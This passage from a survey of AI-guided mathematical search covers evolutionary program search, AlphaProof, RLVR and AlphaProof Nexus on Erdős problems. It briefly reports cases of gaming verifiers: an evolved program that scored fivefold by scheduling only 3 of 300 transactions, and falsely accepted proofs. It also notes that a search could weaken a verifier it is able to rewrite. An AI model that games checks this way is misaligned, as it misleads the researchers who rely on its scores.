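A formulation also includes what the model has to write. *ImprovEvolve* (Kravatskiy, Khrulkov and Oseledets, 2026) has the model write three short routines instead of a complete optimisation program: one to make a starting arrangement, one to improve an arrangement and one to disturb it. A fixed loop alternates disturbing and improving, and keeps any change that helps. The paper tests this on packing 11 equal hexagons into the smallest possible larger hexagon. With the same evolutionary settings and time limits, evolving complete programs gave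 a side length of 3.9296, and evolving the three routines gave 3.9245, a new record. The routines also set records for 12, 15 and 16 hexagons without further evolution, whereas the best complete program produced overlapping hexagons when given more than 11.

### Two experiments with hints

Advice in the prompt changes which parts of the search space the model tries, but not the space itself. ShinkaEvolve's standard prompt for packing 26 circles states the best known total, suggests putting larger circles in the middle and smaller ones at the edges, and names suitable optimisation routines. With this prompt, ShinkaEvolve reached its best known packing in three runs out of three. With a prompt that only described the task, it did so in one of three. This is weak evidence, because if the prompt made no difference and four of the six runs succeeded, all three runs with the standard prompt would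 still be among the successes one time in five.

The same advice worsened the simple methods' results, from 2.632 to 2.626 for independent sampling and from 2.6359 to 2.621 for sequential sampling. Gideoni and colleagues suspect that ShinkaEvolve's developers wrote the prompt after seeing their own system's mistakes, and that it therefore corrects errors the other methods seldom make. Comparing systems that each use their own prompt thus partly compares the prompts. Independent sampling did reach ShinkaEvolve's best packing in an earlier experiment with 1,000 samples, in which Gideoni and colleagues gave it code that computes the best radii for any set of centres.

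In Georgiev and colleagues' experiment, the hint was much smaller. A *Nikodym set* in a finite plane of *q*² points is a set such that every point of the plane lies on a line whose other points are all in the set. The aim is to leave out as many points as possible. When *q* is the square of a prime, a known construction leaves out about *q*^(3/2) points. Without hints, AlphaEvolve left out only on the order of *q* log *q*. For *q* = 101², the known construction leaves out about eleven times as many, ignoring constant factors.

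The researchers reran the experiment and told AlphaEvolve only that a set of the better size was possible, which they could say because someone had already found one. It immediately found sets that left out a small constant times *q*^(3/2) points, and eventually found several that matched the known size. The hint described no construction, though it may have implied one. The exponent 3/2 involves the square root of *q*, and a model trained on text about finite planes could connect that with the smaller number system of √*q* elements inside the larger one. Either way, one sentence made good candidates much more likely while the verifier stayed the same.

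### Evolution and sampling at equal cost

Studies of evolutionary search usually compare it with independent sampling by giving both the same number of candidates. *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* (Oved, Pony and colleagues, 2026) shows that this favours evolution, which uses more tokens (the small pieces of text a model reads or writes) per candidate. Each evolutionary prompt contains the program to be changed and some earlier ones, so a candidate used 16,000 to 39,000 tokens in the paper's runs. Independent samples, which need only the task description, used 4,000 to 6,000 tokens each. The tokens for one evolved candidate could therefore produce about six independent ones.

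They analysed 600 runs of three evolutionary systems on five tasks and compared them with a pool of 8,000 independent programs per task. At equal token cost, evolution beat sampling by 5% or less in 11 of the 15 combinations of system and task, and sampling came out slightly ahead in one. In the other three, all involving the Heilbronn problem, evolution won by 23% to 28%. That problem asks for points placed so that the smallest triangle formed by any three of them is as large as possible. Gideoni and colleagues similarly found that independent sampling came last on the Heilbronn problem, while sequential sampling, which shows the model earlier programs, did best of the $20 methods. Revising earlier programs therefore helps much more on some problems than on others.

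This comparison may understate how well evolution performs, for two reasons. The pool of samples limited the budget, so Oved and colleagues could use only about a fifth of the evolutionary data, and evolution was still improving when the comparison stopped. Also, 5% is a lot for some mathematical problems. AlphaEvolve's packing of 26 circles beat the previous record by less than 0.1%, so evolution's margin of 1% to 4% on circle packing could easily decide who holds a record.

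The largest apparent advantage over sampling came from a program that the verifier should have rejected. On a task about scheduling 300 database transactions, one evolved program scored five times the baseline by scheduling only three of them. After Oved and colleagues required every program to schedule all 300, the system that produced this program beat sampling by only 2%. In the worst run, the 69 best distinct programs all used the same trick, because the search kept selecting high-scoring programs and copying the trick into new ones.

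The search can also contribute little to a cheap record. *LLM-Guided Program Evolution for Circle Packing* (Sander, 2026) reports ten new records for packing between 101 and 114 circles of varying sizes in a square, using a single computer and $27.72 of calls to Claude Fable 5.1. They beat the old records by 2.4% to 5.4%. But the starting program, an ordinary optimiser run from many random arrangements, beat all ten old records before the first model call. Fourteen rounds of evolution then raised the total score by about 1%, nearly all of it in the first five rounds, for about $5.

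The old records were also weak. Anyone with a packing of 101 circles can fit a tiny extra circle into a gap, so the best total for 102 circles must be higher than for 101. Yet the listed record was 5.164 for 101 circles and 5.055 for 102, and the records for 103, 105 and 106 were below 5.164 too. Sander describes several of the model's later ideas as genuine algorithmic innovations, but even if they are, beating the old records didn't require them.

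### Korenblum's constant

Evolutionary search achieved nothing in one late-2026 study of Korenblum's constant. Take two smooth functions of a complex number, *f* and *g*, defined inside a circle of radius 1, and suppose that *f* is never larger in size than *g* at distances greater than *c* from the centre. If *c* is small enough, the total squared size of *f* over the whole disk is also no larger than that of *g*. Korenblum's constant is the largest *c* for which this always holds. In 2025 Chunjie Wang proved that it is at least 0.3554, and the best upper bound is about 0.678.

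Li, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Analytic Constants via Interpretable AI-Guided Lean Proof Refinement*, started ShinkaEvolve from Wang's bound and let it evolve the formal proof with Claude Opus 4.7. None of the 103 programs proved a better bound; 88 passed the verifier with the old value and 15 failed. The model kept resubmitting the starting proof with cosmetic changes and never tried to alter its structure.

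For the method that worked, the researchers translated Wang's argument into a partly formal *blueprint*, a network of definitions and lemmas in Lean that shows how each estimate affects the final constant. Many such proofs use convenient estimates that are looser than necessary, so tightening one improves the result without a new proof. The researchers chose which estimate the agents should try to tighten. One AI agent then planned an improvement, another wrote it in Lean and tested it, and a third ran the checks. Lean checked the logic, and a program that rigorously tracks rounding errors checked the numbers. After four days and 102 rounds, the agents had proved a bound of 0.356565.

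The researchers later restarted from an intermediate value of 0.35646 and removed parts of the system.

| Version | Best bound |
|---|---|
| Full system | 0.35658 |
| One model call per round, with the checker's feedback | 0.35648 |
| Independent samples | no improvement |
| Full system without the blueprint | no improvement |

They ran each version once, on a budget at least equal to the full system's. Without the blueprint, the agents wrote 5,646 lines of Lean, all of it valid, to rebuild background that the blueprint would have supplied. The agents did not attempt a larger constant until they had used three times the full system's budget. Independent sampling failed because none of its three completed samples included the proof file. In the same study's work on another constant, Grothendieck's, independent samples found a real improvement, but all four accepted samples contained the same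 idea. The full system achieved a much larger improvement by changing the proof's structure in a different way and then building a second change on the first. Feedback therefore mattered much more for revising long proofs than on most of the tasks Oved and colleagues tested.

The Grothendieck work also contained a serious false acceptance. The agents appeared to have reduced an error term to 1/268,000. The researchers then directed an audit, which found that the numerical checks had cut off an infinite sum without a rigorous bound on the omitted terms. After repairs, the best proven value was 2/7.

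A different approach soon improved the Korenblum bound far more. The original question concerns every possible pair of functions. A short lemma in Wikström's (2026) *Moment duality and an improved lower bound for Korenblum's constant* replaces it with a search for a single way of spreading a total weight of 1 over the interval from *c*² to 1. If certain weighted averages of *t*, *t*², *t*³ and so on are large enough, and certain others small enough, then *c* is a valid lower bound. Li and colleagues credit Wikström with a bound of 0.4263 by this method, which improves on Wang's bound by about sixty times as much as their agents did.

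### Can a search choose its own formulation?

Gideoni and colleagues stress that experts design the formulation and that current systems leave it fixed. This suggests that people supply the insight and the search only works out its consequences. The ratios above favour this view, since reformulation gained about twenty times as much as search on the uncertainty inequality and about sixty times as much on Korenblum's constant. In both cases, reformulation made a good candidate likely to appear, which is what insight does under the working definition.

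But one can also vary and test the formulation. A program could try going from four Hermite terms to eight on its own, and since every valid function bounds the same constant, scores from different formulations are directly comparable. At $20 each, testing a hundred formulations would cost $2,000. *RankEvolve* (2026), which evolves programs for ranking documents in search results, compared starting programs that ranged from one that kept the standard formula almost intact to one that let evolution reorganise the whole method. The paper suggests running the search from several starting programs, which amounts to a small search over formulations. The Korenblum agents also did some reformulating, and Li and colleagues trace the main improvements in that run to ideas that the agents proposed and carried out with no human edits.

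A new formulation usually needs a new verifier, and a system that can rewrite its verifier can raise its score by weakening it. It is safer to keep one fixed check of the original question and let everything else change. Lean makes this possible because the final theorem stays the same whatever lemmas are used to prove it. The Korenblum agents without a blueprint had roughly this freedom and made no progress, but that was a single attempt by mid-2026 models.

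Adding terms to a sum is also a very different kind of change from inventing Wikström's lemma. A search can work through the possible numbers of terms, but nobody had a list of alternatives that included the lemma, so a proposer would have to think of it. These comparisons show that how the problem was formulated often contributed far more than the choice of search method. They don't show that the formulation has to come from a person, because almost none of the searches were set up to change it.

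## AlphaProof: learning to prove theorems from a proof checker

AlphaEvolve's evaluators can show which of two packings is better, but Lean only accepts or rejects a proof. It rejects a proof with one missing step just as it rejects nonsense, which is why FunSearch's designers left theorem proving out. AlphaProof, which Google DeepMind announced in July 2024, uses its own attempts to learn how to score unfinished proofs. *Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning* (Hubert, Mehta et al., 2025) reports that AlphaProof trained on millions of statements and solved three problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad.

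### Proof search as a game

A user can build a Lean proof one step at a time. At each step Lean displays a *state*, which lists the goals still to prove and the facts available for each. The user enters a *tactic*, a short command such as "use induction on *k*". Lean carries it out and displays the new state, or an error if the tactic doesn't apply. The proof is complete when no goals are left.

AlphaProof treats theorem proving as a one-player game in which states are positions and tactics are moves. It adapts AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that learned chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself. A neural network with 3 billion parameters proposes tactics for a given state and estimates how many more tactics the proof will need. Each tactic scores −1, so a state that needs three more has a value of −3.

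Lample, Lachaux and colleagues (2022), in *HyperTree Proof Search for Neural Theorem Proving*, give a small example from an earlier system at Meta. Suppose we know that *n* ≤ *m* and want to prove that *n* + *k* ≤ *m* + *k*. Induction on *k* splits the goal in two:

- *n* + 0 ≤ *m* + 0, which is the fact we started with, so one tactic finishes it.
- If *n* + *k* ≤ *m* + *k*, then *n* + *k* + 1 ≤ *m* + *k* + 1. One tactic removes the 1 from both sides, and a second points out that the result is the assumption.

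After the induction step, three tactics remain. If 20 tactics are legal at every point, a search that treats the three as a single sequence has 20 × 20 × 20 = 8,000 sequences to try. A search that works on the two subgoals separately has 20 + 20 × 20 = 420. The saving grows quickly with proof length: two subgoals of five steps each give about 10¹³ combined sequences but 6.4 million separate ones. The search can also keep a finished subgoal while it works on the other.

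Some splits produce subgoals that depend on each other. To prove that some whole number lies between 3 and 5, for example, one can leave the number blank and try to prove "blank > 3" and "blank < 5". Filling in 10 proves the first subgoal but makes the second false. Lample and colleagues therefore check which subgoals share a blank and keep those together.

AlphaProof takes the value of a split goal from its longest branch. The example uses four tactics in all, but its longest branch has three, so its value is −3. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (Chen and Jiang, 2026) explains that the search works first on whichever subgoal looks hardest, because the proof can't be finished until that subgoal is proved. Lample and colleagues instead estimated the probability of proving each subgoal and multiplied these probabilities. Two subgoals with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5 give their parent goal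 a probability of 0.45.

The search repeats three steps. First, it follows a path down the tree of states it has already explored, favoring tactics that the network rates as likely and that have led to good values, with a bonus for those it has rarely tried. Then, at the end of the path, it samples six new tactics at a time and runs them in Lean, which rejects the invalid ones. Finally, it estimates the value of each new state and updates the average values along the path.

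Search is harder in theorem proving than in Go. A Go board has at most 361 points to play on, but the number of possible tactics is unlimited, so the program can consider only those that the network proposes. AlphaProof partly compensates by sampling more tactics at states it visits often. A poor move in Go may still lead to a win, but a legal tactic can turn a provable goal into an unprovable one, with no signal that further search from there is futile. Other legal tactics lead back to a goal already on the path. In one run of *NanoProof* (Kripner and Straka, 2026), a small open reconstruction of AlphaProof's method, 18% of otherwise valid tactics did this.

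The value estimate provides a graded score, which Lean does not. Its mistakes do less damage than those of a reward model that picks the final answer in best-of-n sampling. A bad estimate can send the search down a hopeless branch, but Lean still has to accept the finished proof.

### Eighty million statements

The network first trained on about 300 billion tokens of code and mathematical text, and then on 300,000 examples from Mathlib, Lean's library of formal mathematics. Each example paired a proof state with the tactic a person had used there. This training taught the network to write legal and plausible tactics. To improve further, it needed far more problems than people had written in Lean.

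DeepMind therefore trained a version of Gemini to translate problems from ordinary language into Lean. This model turned about one million problems into about 80 million formal statements. The system then spent half of its attempts at each statement trying to prove it and half trying to disprove it.

Many of the translations were wrong, but a mistranslated problem is still a precise statement. Suppose the original problem is to prove that every prime greater than 2 is odd, and the translation leaves out "greater than 2". The number 2 disproves the new statement. Lean can check that disproof as strictly as any proof, and the network can learn from its steps. A mistranslation is serious when someone wants the answer to the original question, but for practice the system only needs a statement it can settle and learn from.

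Some translations are of little use for training, such as those that can be proved in a line or two because their assumptions contradict each other. To limit the waste, AlphaProof gives the greatest weight in training to statements that it proves on some attempts and not on others, according to the supplement of Hubert and colleagues. A statement still undecided after several attempts gets a tenth of that weight, one that it proves reliably gets a thousandth, and one that it has disproved gets none. The first attempt at a statement gets 250 rounds of search, and each failure raises the allowance for the next attempt by 17%, up to a limit of 16,000 rounds, reached after 27 failures.

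When Lean accepts a proof, the proof's states and tactics become training data. The network learns to propose those tactics in those states and to predict how many steps remained. Search finds proofs that the network's first guesses would miss, and training moves those guesses toward what search found. This cycle resembles amplification followed by distillation. According to Chen and Jiang, training took tens of thousands of TPU-days, where a TPU-day is one of Google's AI chips running for a day.

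The method also works with far less compute, though not nearly as well. Kripner and Straka trained NanoProof with less than a ten-thousandth of AlphaProof's compute. It proved 50.8% of the test problems in miniF2F, a set of competition and undergraduate problems, within 16 attempts each. The program connecting their prover to Lean accepted some invalid proofs. A system that trains on whatever passes would learn to produce more of these, so Kripner and Straka fixed the fault and separately re-checked every proof as a complete Lean file.

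### Practising on variants of one problem

On a hard problem, even a well-trained network may never find a proof. If each attempt has a one-in-a-million chance of success, thousands of attempts will probably all fail, and the network can learn nothing from them. *Test-time reinforcement learning* addresses this by continuing the training on a single problem. A language model writes up to millions of variants of the target problem. Some drop a condition or treat a special case, while others generalise the problem or carry it over to a related setting. AlphaProof practises on the variants together with the target, and some of the variants are easy enough to prove.

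One of the proofs in Hubert and colleagues' supplement gives an idea of what practice could teach. The problem, from the 2020 Olympiad, takes four numbers *a* ≥ *b* ≥ *c* ≥ *d* > 0 that add up to 1, and asks for a proof that

(*a* + 2*b* + 3*c* + 4*d*) *a*ᵃ *b*ᵇ *c*ᶜ *d*ᵈ < 1.

AlphaProof's proof has two steps. The first uses a standard inequality between weighted averages to show that the product of powers is at most *a*² + *b*² + *c*² + *d*², which leaves an inequality between polynomials to prove. The second gives that inequality and some hints, including the cubes of *a* − *b*, *b* − *c* and *c* − *d*, to a Mathlib routine that searches for proofs of such inequalities. AlphaProof had to choose the standard inequality and the hints, but the routine did the tedious searching, much as ordinary code does most of the trying in AlphaEvolve's search mode.

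A natural variant has only two numbers: if *a* ≥ *b* > 0 and *a* + *b* = 1, then (*a* + 2*b*) *a*ᵃ *b*ᵇ < 1. The same first step bounds the left side by (1 + *b*)(1 − 2*b* + 2*b*²), which equals 1 − *b* + 2*b*³. This is less than 1 because *b* is at most 1/2. A network that had proved this variant would be more likely to try the same first step on the full problem. The variants give the search a series of easier targets and so partly substitute for a graded score.

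Lample and colleagues found an early sign that such practice could help. Their system, trained on human proofs, proved 65.4% of a set of theorems it had not seen before. After it trained on its own attempts at those theorems, without seeing human proofs of them, it proved 82.6%.

### The 2024 Olympiad

Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) reports that AlphaProof solved three of the competition's six problems, two in algebra and one in number theory. One of these was the hardest problem in the competition, which only five of the 609 contestants solved. AlphaGeometry 2, a separate system for geometry, solved a fourth problem in 19 seconds. Neither system solved the two combinatorics problems.

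The four solutions each earned full marks, for a total of 28 points out of 42. That was at the top of the silver-medal range, one point below the gold threshold, which 58 contestants reached. Contestants have two sessions of four and a half hours, but the AI systems solved one problem within minutes and took up to three days on the others. During that time, AlphaProof practised on variants of the contest problems.

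People also translated the problems into Lean by hand. A mistranslation does little harm in training, but here it could have led AlphaProof to prove a different statement from the one in the problem.

AlphaProof also had help from another AI model, Gemini 1.5 Pro. Four of the six problems asked contestants to find something, such as all pairs of numbers with a certain property, but Lean needs a specific answer in the statement before anyone can prove it. According to a passage of the Nature paper quoted in *AlphaProof Paper (discussion)* (Wieser, 2025), Gemini, which could run Python code, generated hundreds of candidate answers, and AlphaProof then tried to prove or disprove them. The candidates included the right answers to all four problems. AlphaProof proved three of these answers but not the fourth, which was for one of the combinatorics problems.

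### Results by compute budget

Hubert and colleagues also tested AlphaProof on past Olympiad problems and on problems from the Putnam, a competition for North American undergraduates. The table gives the percentage solved in some of the subjects they list. The first two rows are results with tree search alone, and the last two are results with test-time reinforcement learning added.

| Compute per problem | Olympiad algebra | Olympiad number theory | Olympiad combinatorics | Putnam algebra | Putnam number theory |
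|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 TPU-minutes | 44.8 | 38.6 | 11.2 | 26.9 | 27.2 |
| 12 TPU-hours | 53.1 | 61.3 | 13.5 | 41.2 | 39.5 |
| 50 TPU-days | 67.9 | 70.3 | 17.6 | 48.7 | 57.6 |
| 500 TPU-days | 72.6 | 75.7 | 20.3 | 61.5 | 66.7 |

Increasing the budget 360,000-fold, from the smallest to the largest, roughly doubles the share of number theory problems solved and raises the share of combinatorics problems solved from one in nine to one in five. The two misses in 2024 were therefore typical of the system.

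It is hard to tell from these figures how much the practice on variants contributes, because the compute budget rises a hundredfold when that practice begins. That step brought a bigger gain than the 360-fold increase before it in Olympiad algebra, but a much smaller one in Olympiad number theory. A fair test would run plain tree search with the same 50 TPU-days.

### What has happened since

Google DeepMind (2025) announced that an advanced version of Gemini Deep Think had solved five of the six problems at the July 2025 Olympiad and scored 35 points, enough for a gold medal. The Olympiad's president confirmed the result. The model read the official problems and wrote its proofs in ordinary mathematical prose within the contestants' time limit. Analytics India Magazine reports that an OpenAI model also scored 35, according to three former medallists who graded each of its proofs. Neither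 result depended on a formal check. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) describes that summer as a tipping point, after which mathematicians who had thought AI models too error-prone began to try them.

In this contest, a better proposer made up for the lack of a verifier that could check many attempts. Expert graders could read one proof per problem, but not a million. Without a formal check, a system has to be right often enough, or judge its own drafts well enough, to submit a proof worth grading.

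Formal provers improved just as fast. *Seed-Prover 1.5* (2025) reports that ByteDance's system solved five of the same six Olympiad problems in Lean, the slowest in 16.5 hours. It also solved 87.9% of PutnamBench, a collection of Putnam problems in Lean, compared with 56.1% for AlphaProof using 500 TPU-days per problem. By January 2026, Aleph Prover had solved 668 of the 672 problems at an average cost of $68, according to the leaderboard in *A Minimal Agent for Automated Theorem Proving* (2026). Errors in the benchmark accounted for some of the remaining failures. *h1* (2026) reports that several systems solved all 672 problems after the benchmark's maintainers corrected some faulty formal statements.

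Many of the strongest provers since AlphaProof use large language models that write long stretches of proof, read Lean's error messages and revise, instead of searching one tactic at a time. Seed-Prover's first version solved 243 of miniF2F's 244 test problems this way. Kripner and Straka argue that this doesn't make tree search obsolete, since nobody has compared the two approaches at equal compute. They expect the best system may combine them. In 2026 AlphaProof became a tool that a larger agent could call.

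### Does training on accepted answers add abilities?

AlphaProof is an example of *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR), a method now common in training language models. The model attempts a problem many times, a verifier marks each attempt, and training makes the successful ones more likely. In mathematics the verifier often just compares the final answer with the correct one, and in programming it runs tests. RLVR clearly raises scores, but it is less clear whether the trained model can do anything that the *base model*, the one it started from, couldn't do with enough tries.

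Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* by measuring coverage with *k* samples per problem. They compared base models with their RLVR-trained versions on mathematics, programming and questions about images. The trained models did better with one sample, but the base models caught up and then overtook them as *k* rose into the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics questions, a base model with 32 billion parameters led its trained version by about nine percentage points at 128 samples.

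A made-up example shows how the curves can cross. Suppose the base model has a 5% chance of solving each of two problems on one try, and training raises the first to 90% and lowers the second to 0%. Average success on one try rises from 5% to 45%, but coverage with 100 tries falls from over 99% to 50%. Yue and colleagues saw this pattern within a single training run, where success on one try rose from 26.1% to 42.5% on the training problems while coverage at 256 samples fell.

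The base models' late gains could have come from lucky guesses, so the researchers read the reasoning behind correct answers to very hard questions. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, the base model produced at least one sound solution to 24 of 25 such questions, and the trained model to 23 of 25. The same crossing appeared in programming, where it is nearly impossible to guess a program that passes every test.

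They also looked at *perplexity*, which is low when a model predicts a text well. The trained model's solutions had low perplexity for the base model, so the base model was already likely to write similar solutions. This evidence is weaker because it comes from two problems with 16 solutions each. They concluded that the trained models' abilities came from the base model and stayed within its limits.

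Distillation gave the opposite result. A small model trained on worked solutions from DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger model, had higher coverage than its base model at every *k*. A model can therefore learn new reasoning from a stronger one. But DeepSeek-R1 had itself been trained with RLVR, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the reasoning the small model learned came from that training.

The way RLVR learns explains much of this. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) points out that if none of the model's samples for a problem are correct, there is no successful reasoning to reinforce. Training runs often draw about eight samples per problem. If the model solves a problem one time in a hundred, eight samples include a success only about 8% of the time. Training on easier problems also makes the model's answers less varied, and its rare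 solutions to hard problems can disappear. The paper argues that a suitable curriculum can take a model past this limit.

Later work has weakened the strong form of Yue and colleagues' conclusion. Total coverage can fall even when a model learns to solve new problems, because it may lose the ability to solve others. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracked only the problems that the base model had failed 256 times in a row. During ordinary RLVR, the model learned to solve a fair number of them, but losses on other problems increasingly offset the gain.

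That finding has its own weakness, because the trained model may have solved some of the "new" problems by chance. If the base model has a one-in-a-thousand chance of solving a problem on each try, it will fail 256 times in a row 77% of the time, and in a fresh set of 256 tries it will succeed at least once 23% of the time with no training. A second experiment in the same paper avoids this weakness. The researchers trained a model only on problems where all eight of the base model's samples had failed, and its coverage at 256 samples rose above the base model's on difficult benchmarks. So the loss of coverage depends at least partly on which problems are used for training.

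*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) recommends treating training as three separate jobs: preserving rare correct solutions, making reliable ones more frequent, and discovering new ones. Its method helps the model keep its ability to solve problems that the base model solves only occasionally. Most of the benefit came from preserving this ability, which supports Yue and colleagues' account of standard training. The tests covered one family of models and two sets of mathematics problems.

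Researchers have also studied the models' internals, with mixed results. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) identifies 13 internal features that had no measurable role in reasoning early in training but a clear one by the end, and takes them as evidence of new abilities. The most recent of these studies, *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (November 2026), finds that training changed which answers the model gave but not how it represented arithmetic errors. Both findings can be right, since the first concerns only those 13 features and the second only arithmetic errors.

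Part of the dispute is about what counts as new. Almost any model would succeed with unlimited attempts, so "what the base model can do" is meaningful only for a stated number of attempts. Suppose a proof needs ten tactics in a row, and the base model picks each correct one 1% of the time. It will write the whole proof once in 10²⁰ attempts on average. If training raises each chance to 50%, it will do so about once in a thousand. Training only made a possible proof more likely, but before training no computer could have found that proof by sampling. Under the working definition, a change of that size counts as insight.

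AlphaProof also avoids some of the limits that Yue and colleagues found. Its tree search can find proofs that the network would almost never write in one go, so it can learn from successes that plain sampling would miss. When it finds no proof of the target problem, it can still learn from proofs of easier variants. Yue and colleagues studied models that sampled whole answers to a fixed set of problems, and they suggested better exploration and many-step interaction with an environment as possible ways past the limit. AlphaProof has both, but the table doesn't show how many of the same problems the network could have solved before reinforcement learning with an equally large search, which we would need to know to tell whether AlphaProof gets past the limit.

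## Attempts on open problems in 2026: AlphaProof Nexus and the Navier–Stokes run

Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues ran the first large test of formal proof search on open problems, reported in *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (2026). Unlike Olympiad problems, which all have known solutions, open problems may have none, and when a search for a proof fails, nobody can tell whether the statement was false, the proof was out of reach or the search stopped too early.

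AlphaProof Nexus is a family of AI agents from Google DeepMind that write proofs in Lean. The most elaborate agent tried 353 problems that the mathematician Paul Erdős and his collaborators had left open, and it solved nine, including two questions from 1970. Each solution cost a few hundred dollars. The team took every Erdős problem that a public collection had stated in Lean in February 2026, so it did not pick the easy ones, though the collection is skewed toward problems that suit Lean. The agent also proved 44 of 492 conjectures from the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS), a public catalogue of number sequences. Gemini had selected the 492 from 2,649 open conjectures, leaving out famous ones, and translated them into Lean.

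### Four agents

All four agents edit a *proof sketch*, a Lean file that compiles but may still have gaps marked "sorry". In the basic agent, several copies of Gemini 3.1 Pro work on the same theorem independently. Each copy edits its sketch, reads Lean's error messages and edits again. If gaps remain at the end of a session, the copy adds a comment on what it has learned, and its next session starts from that sketch. Running a hundred copies is therefore best-of-n sampling in which each sample is a long series of corrected drafts.

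Another agent can also send gaps to AlphaProof, which here ran plain tree search without practising on variants. AlphaProof returns a proof, a disproof or neither. A disproof shows that the agent's plan depends on something false.

The evolutionary agent lets the copies share a database of sketches, and the full agent combines this database with AlphaProof. Evolution has to favour the more promising unfinished proofs, but Lean can only confirm that a sketch compiles and still has gaps. A cheaper model, Gemini 3.0 Flash, therefore ranks the sketches seven at a time, with instructions to prefer those whose gaps are routine technical facts over those that omit the central idea.

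The system turns these rankings into Elo ratings, like those of chess players. Each sketch has a strength λ and a rating of 1200 + 400 log₁₀ λ. A sketch of strength λ₁ should rank above one of strength λ₂ with probability λ₁/(λ₁ + λ₂), so a lead of 400 points means ten times the strength and a 91% chance of ranking higher. In an example from the paper, three sketches have ratings of 1,480, 1,505 and 1,520. The highest-rated sketch would rank above the lowest-rated only about 56% of the time.

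To choose which sketch to develop next, the system takes the 64 with the highest ratings and rescales the ratings to values *q* between 0 and 1. It then favours sketches with a high value of

*q* + 0.2 √*V* / (*v* + 1),

where *v* is the number of times it has already chosen this sketch and *V* is the total for all 64. After 100 choices, a sketch that has never had a turn gets a bonus of 2, and one that has had nine turns gets 0.2. Even a low-rated newcomer among the 64 soon gets a turn. Like AlphaProof's own value estimates, the ratings only guide the search.

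### From a failed lemma to a proof

Let *A* be the set of whole numbers whose base-3 digits are all 0 or 1 (0, 1, 3, 4, 9, 10 and so on), and let *B* be the same for base 4 (0, 1, 4, 5, 16, 17 and so on). Erdős problem 125 is whether the share of numbers up to *N* that equal a member of *A* plus a member of *B* stays above some fixed positive level as *N* grows. The question had been open since 1996. Counting pairs doesn't settle it, because *A* has roughly *N*^0.63 members up to *N* and *B* roughly *N*^0.5, giving about *N*^1.13 pairs, enough to cover every number if few of the sums coincided.

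In the session that Tsoukalas and colleagues reproduce, the model guessed that the answer was no and wrote a proof sketch with several lemmas. AlphaProof proved three lemmas about the sizes of the sets but failed on a fourth, that the share drops to zero, which was nearly the whole problem. The model then commented that this lemma was too monolithic and broke it up. It added a lemma that some power of 3 is almost equal to some power of 4, and another about the gaps between sums at a scale where two such powers nearly agree. The original lemma now had to follow from these. After a few more edits, AlphaProof proved everything in under three minutes.

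The powers 3⁵ = 243 and 4⁴ = 256 show why the plan works. Any member of *A* is 243 times a smaller member of *A*, plus at most 121, and any member of *B* is 256 times a smaller member of *B*, plus at most 85. If 243 and 256 were equal, every sum would be 243 times a smaller sum, plus at most 206. Each smaller sum would then account for at most 207 of the 243 numbers starting at 243 times itself, so at the larger scale, the share of numbers that are sums would be at most 85% of the share at the smaller scale.

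The powers are not equal, and the mismatch matters more as the numbers grow. But the ratio of a power of 4 to a power of 3 can come as close to 1 as we like, so we can always pick a better-matched pair. Each round reduces the share by at least 1% of its current value. After 459 rounds the share is below 1%, and further rounds bring it as close to zero as we like. The proof does not show whether the share rises again between these scales.

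AlphaProof's reply showed the model which lemma remained unproved, but not how to prove it. The model came up with the idea of matching the powers, which was the insight under the working definition because it made the remaining pieces easy enough for AlphaProof to prove.

### What the proposer contributed

The team later ran all four agents on the nine problems that the full agent had solved. The basic agent, with 100 independent tries per problem, solved all nine. The full agent was two to five times cheaper on problems 125 and 138 but cost about twice as much on the rest. The team didn't run the basic agent on the problems that the full agent had missed, so this comparison can't show whether it would have solved any of them.

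Changing the model mattered much more than changing the agent. The researchers put two smaller models, Gemini 3.0 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, into the basic agent and gave each 100 tries per problem over 24 hours, but neither solved any of the nine. AlphaProof alone also solved none, with about 64 TPU-hours per problem. The smaller models had the same feedback from Lean as the larger one, so feedback could not make up for a weak proposer in this test. But a hundred failures suggest only that the chance of success per try was below about 3%. The smaller models were also given the same number of tries as the larger one rather than the same budget, and many more cheap tries might have solved something.

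Some of the missing proofs were short. Problem 138 concerns the van der Waerden number *W*(*k*), the smallest *N* such that any colouring of the numbers 1 to *N* in red and blue contains *k* equally spaced numbers of one colour. For example, *W*(3) is 9. A question from 1981 is whether the gap between *W*(*k*) and *W*(*k* + 1) grows without limit. The agent proved that it does by showing that the gap is at least *k*.

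The construction starts with a red-blue colouring of the numbers below *W*(*k*) that has no *k* equally spaced numbers of one colour, then adds *k* more numbers one at a time. Each new number is coloured red unless that would complete a red sequence of *k* + 1 equally spaced numbers, in which case it is coloured blue. This fails only if a red sequence of *k* numbers with spacing *r* and a blue one with spacing *b* both lead up to the same new number *x*. Each sequence must contain a number added earlier, so *r* and *b* are both less than *k*. But then *x* − *rb* is *b* steps back along the red sequence and *r* steps back along the blue one, so it would have to be both red and blue, which is impossible.

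This proof required no new theory. After the results came out, participants on the Erdős problems website pointed out that problem 846 also follows from an argument already in the literature. A small change to a construction in the original paper would have settled the two questions from 1970, although several mathematicians had worked on them. Some of the solutions the search found were evidently within reach of people who knew the subject.

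### What the cost figures omit

The "few hundred dollars" covers only successful searches. The full agent failed on 344 problems, and the paper doesn't report what those attempts cost. If every problem had cost $300, the run would have cost about $106,000, or nearly $12,000 per solution. The failures may well have cost more than $300 each, since the agent gave up on a problem only after 3,000 sessions.

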